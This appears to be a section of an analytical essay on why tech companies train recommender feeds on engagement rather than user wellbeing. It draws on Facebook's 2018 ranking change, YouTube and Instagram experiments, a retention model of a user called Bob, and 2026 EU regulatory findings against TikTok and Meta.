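Delay may be a more lasting obstacle than any weakness in the algorithms. Developers must wait five years to learn whether people are glad, five years later, that they followed an assistant's advice, and by then the assistant will have been replaced many times. Simulated hindsight can shorten the wait only where someone already knows what such advice tends to lead to.

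## Why companies choose engagement and profit as objectives

Suppose the company behind Bob's feed could measure tonight how glad he will be in five years about how he spent his evening. It would train on that number if it wanted him to be glad, or if the number helped it predict revenue. Otherwise it would keep training on the minutes he spends on the feed. Better methods for learning what people want can therefore close the gap where companies don't know what people want, but not where they know and earn more by providing something else. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of glossy products, knowing more about users even helps a platform exploit them.

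Companies that sell advertising profit from engagement. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 by selling its users' attention to advertisers. Advertisers pay for that attention whether or not users later regret giving it. But users have to keep coming back, so the company also has some reason to care what they think. Looking at what companies did once they learned that serving users better would reduce engagement can help show whether they pursued engagement out of ignorance or because it was profitable.

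### What a company means by an objective

The claim that "Facebook optimises for engagement" could describe a formula or the aim of the whole business. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which such a claim could apply. The review draws on published and leaked evidence and on a workshop with 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms.

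| Level | What the company uses it for | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily users, revenue |
| Holdback | Judging 6 to 12 months of work against a group of users who didn't get the new features | Change in daily users |
| Launch | Deciding whether to release a change after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks and views |
| Value function | Ranking items | Predicted chance of a click |

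The reward in RL is usually a short-term measure, such as clicks. A company can sincerely want people to be using its app next year and still release whichever changes raise clicks within two weeks.

Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement because it gets people to use them more. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. Several platforms told the workshop that people with chronological feeds also came back less often, and that the difference lasted for months or years. However, the ranked feeds in these comparisons also used measures of quality, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement alone.

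Platforms often don't even know what would make them money. According to Cunningham and colleagues, there is no agreed method for finding the weights on clicks, comments and other user actions that would keep the most users over the long term. Testing the weights would take many large, long experiments, and past data mix up the effects of the weights with differences between users.

### Replacing one measure with another

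The response to clickbait is an early example of platforms changing what they measure. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies that had ranked by clicks began to count how long people stayed on a page before returning. Facebook also compared how many people shared a post with how many clicked on it. Later, companies including Facebook trained models on examples people had labelled as clickbait, and these models worked better than the handmade measures.

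Stray and colleagues find the same steps in other cases. Designers notice and name a problem, collect labelled examples, train a model to recognise it, and adjust the ranking. The process can take months or years for each problem, and it favours problems that designers and their friends happen to notice. A repair can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, counting time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

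This history is some evidence that companies choose flawed measures out of ignorance, since they dropped measures when they saw them fail. But clickbait was an easy case, because it annoyed users and was also bad for business.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced a much larger change. Mosseri (2018), who ran the news feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts from friends and family and posts likely to start conversations. He added that the company would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote, "I'm changing the goal I give our product teams" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for wellbeing than contact with other people, and he expected time on Facebook to fall.

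The company accepted that people would spend somewhat less time on its platform. Nieman Lab quotes Zuckerberg as saying that its changes had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. But Hagey and Horwitz, who reviewed internal documents, report a second motive for the changes. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

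Facebook measured success with a points system.

| What a user did | Points |
|---|---|
| Liked a post | 1 |
| Reacted with an emoji, reshared without adding text, or replied to an invitation | 5 |
| Wrote a significant comment or message, reshared with text, or confirmed attendance at an event | 30 |

The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reports that, starting in 2017, Facebook's ranking gave five points to each emoji reaction, including the angry face, and one point to a like. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

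In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed post about the supposed faults of white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and no share included text, the post earned 545,000 points before multipliers, the same as a post with 545,000 likes. A furious reply would have earned the same 30 points as a comment offering a friend advice. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts was amplifying angry voices.

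Politicians adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

The effect on users is less clear. Time on Facebook fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. People found posts from close contacts more meaningful, but in repeated surveys that summer many said their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a company experiment in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A company survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Both comparisons would miss any harm from angrier posts that also reached people with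 the old ranking.

Facebook's original choice of formula seems to have been a mistake made in ignorance. The company wanted conversations between friends, but it chose a proxy that also rewarded quarrels and did not foresee how publishers would respond. Its later handling of the formula looks more like a response to incentives. Its data scientists identified a part of the formula that promoted posts people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the company's interaction measure.

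Facebook began expanding tests of a similar change for political posts in August 2021. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the feed's ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement measures had come to outweigh the benefits. A spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing long before Facebook existed. The internal documents reached the public through journalists, who chose what to quote, and the documents don't show how much the wider change would have reduced engagement. They do show that knowing about a problem was not enough to get it fixed. The conflict did not depend on RL, because the ranking relied on predictions and hand-set weights.

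### When quality pays for itself

Improving what people see doesn't always cost a company users. Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases in which the result changed with time.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube began counting viewing time as well as clicks in 2012 | Clicks fell | More people kept using YouTube |
| YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style | Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks | After three months it was higher than in a comparison group |
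| Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a test group | Views were up about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |

A team that looked only at the early results would have made the wrong choice each time, even if it cared only about app use. Launch tests usually last a week or two, so part of the gap may come from a company measuring its own interests too soon. This is a milder version of Christiano's point about goals that people can measure quickly.

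Longer experiments help, but they require withholding the improvement from some users. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide.

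Users and companies can also both gain from changes to notifications. Meta (2022) describes replacing an Instagram model that predicted clicks with one that estimated how much difference sending a notification would make. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no fall in engagement. The dropped notifications were presumably worth little to users or the company, much like those Facebook's RL system learned to withhold. A harder test of Meta's motives would be whether it drops notifications that annoy users but reliably bring them back, which its account doesn't cover.

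Five of the seven platforms at the workshop also used surveys about individual posts in some way. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%. In another Facebook analysis, a model trained partly on people closing posts they disliked raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models predicted whether users would stay, although Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

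Companies still know little about what people want. One platform reported that its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Broader questions, such as whether a ranking change improves wellbeing, are even harder to answer. Ranking changes usually move wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, and most don't measurably change satisfaction with the platform. To detect a change of 0.01 standard deviations by the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 157,000 answers in each group. A team that wanted to maximise wellbeing would often be unable to tell whether its latest change had helped.

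Giving people controls doesn't solve this problem, because few people use them. When Meta let people hide the number of likes, only 0.72% did so. When it hid the number by default, 35% left it hidden. A company can therefore offer a useful option without giving up much engagement, as long as it leaves the option off by default.

### Do dissatisfied people leave?

In a training video about the 2018 change, a Facebook employee said, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." If that is right, a company that plans far enough ahead has to take Bob's interests into account, and the further ahead it plans, the closer its choices should be to the ones he would make.

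In this invented example, Bob uses a feed for a fixed number of hours each month until he leaves for good. His expected total hours are his monthly hours divided by his monthly chance of leaving.

| | Hours a month | Chance of leaving, if leaving is easy | Total hours | Chance of leaving, if leaving is hard | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed full of quarrels | 30 | 10% | 300 | 2% | 1,500 |
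| Feed Bob prefers | 25 | 5% | 500 | 1.8% | 1,389 |

A company that considers only this month shows Bob the quarrels whether or not he can leave easily. A far-sighted company shows him the feed he prefers if he can leave easily, and the quarrels if he can't. He spends a sixth fewer hours on the feed he prefers, so it earns the company more in the long run only if it cuts his chance of leaving by more than a sixth.

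Bob may find it hard to leave because his friends are all on the platform, he opens the app out of habit, or the alternatives are no better. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps. Even when Bob can leave easily, he may keep visiting a feed that is no better than his next-best option, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A company with a longer horizon also has more reason to change what Bob wants, if that will keep him coming back.

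Retention can also miss serious harm to a small group. If a feed harmed one user in a hundred and all of them left, a 2% rise in use among everyone else would more than make up for the loss. Cunningham and colleagues mention diet videos, which may be fine for most people but not for someone with an eating disorder. YouTube has tried to address this by reducing unhealthy viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of reducing the average across all users.

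People who don't use a system have even less influence over it. Stray and colleagues give the example of driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. Residents who never installed the app can't delete it in protest. Likewise, a Polish voter who has never used Facebook still has to live with parties that have learned to attack each other.

Better reinforcement learning could help a company find a feed that people keep using for years. Whether this is good for those people depends on why they keep using it.

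### What the law says about objectives

Regulators can change a company's incentives by making harm expensive. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those from recommender systems, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, used them against three feeds.

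The European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* in February 2026 and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* in July. In November it published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, about repeated recommendations of videos on subjects such as sadness and body image.

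| Finding | What the Commission wants from the recommender | Other changes it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February | "Adapting" it, without saying how | Switching off infinite scroll over time, screen breaks |
| Instagram and Facebook, 10 July | Making it "less engagement-oriented" | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, screen breaks |
| TikTok's For You feed, 6 November | Relying on what users say they want, instead of signals such as viewing time | None reported |

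The November finding addresses the engagement objective most directly. According to Martin, officials told journalists that it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that the case addressed "a business model".

All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false" and the November one "fundamentally inaccurate" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026; Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Meta also disagreed, saying the Commission had not properly considered the company's steps to protect teenagers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's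 owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

It is uncertain whether the findings will survive in court. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), by Julian Morgan, argues that their legal basis is weak because the DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll, autoplay or optimising for engagement. The Commission took about 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a fine in its case against X. At that pace, it would decide the first TikTok case in mid-2027 and the November one in spring 2028, before any appeals.

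Regulators also have to choose measures, and companies can satisfy a measure without reducing the harm. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok has a tool meant to break up runs of similar videos that are within its rules but may be harmful when repeated. TikTok cited removals of videos that broke the rules as evidence that the remaining risk was only medium, but those removals don't measure whether the tool works. It also measured its user controls by how many people had adopted them, not by their effect. The European Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

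The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission introduced on 17 September 2026, would deal with the objective more explicitly. Martin reports that it would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve it (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Its effect would depend heavily on how courts interpret "solely", because a score that gave 99% of its weight to viewing time and 1% to survey answers might comply while changing almost nothing.

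The EU's other rules mostly concern what a child sees or how the app works. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) describes 2025 guidelines that advise platforms to make children's accounts private by default and adapt recommendations to reduce harmful exposure. According to Isola, the planned Digital Fairness Act may require platforms to let users switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

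New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws define such feeds mainly by their use of information about the user, so they regulate personalisation rather than the objective a feed maximises. A feed that showed every child the most-clicked videos in the country could fall outside them. Claims for damages can cover more kinds of feed, because they make companies pay for harm without specifying a design. Verfassungsblog mentioned in July 2026 that US courts had recently found Meta and TikTok liable for addictive design. TikTok has also settled a case in Alabama, though EU officials told journalists that the settlement "does not go as deep" into its recommender system as their own case.

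None of these laws requires a company to adopt a particular topline objective. Even the Commission's November demand concerns the signals that go into TikTok's ranking. TikTok could comply by asking users what they want, and still keep only the changes that raise revenue. If someone can prove that a feed harms people, fines and damages affect that choice more directly, because they make the feed less profitable.
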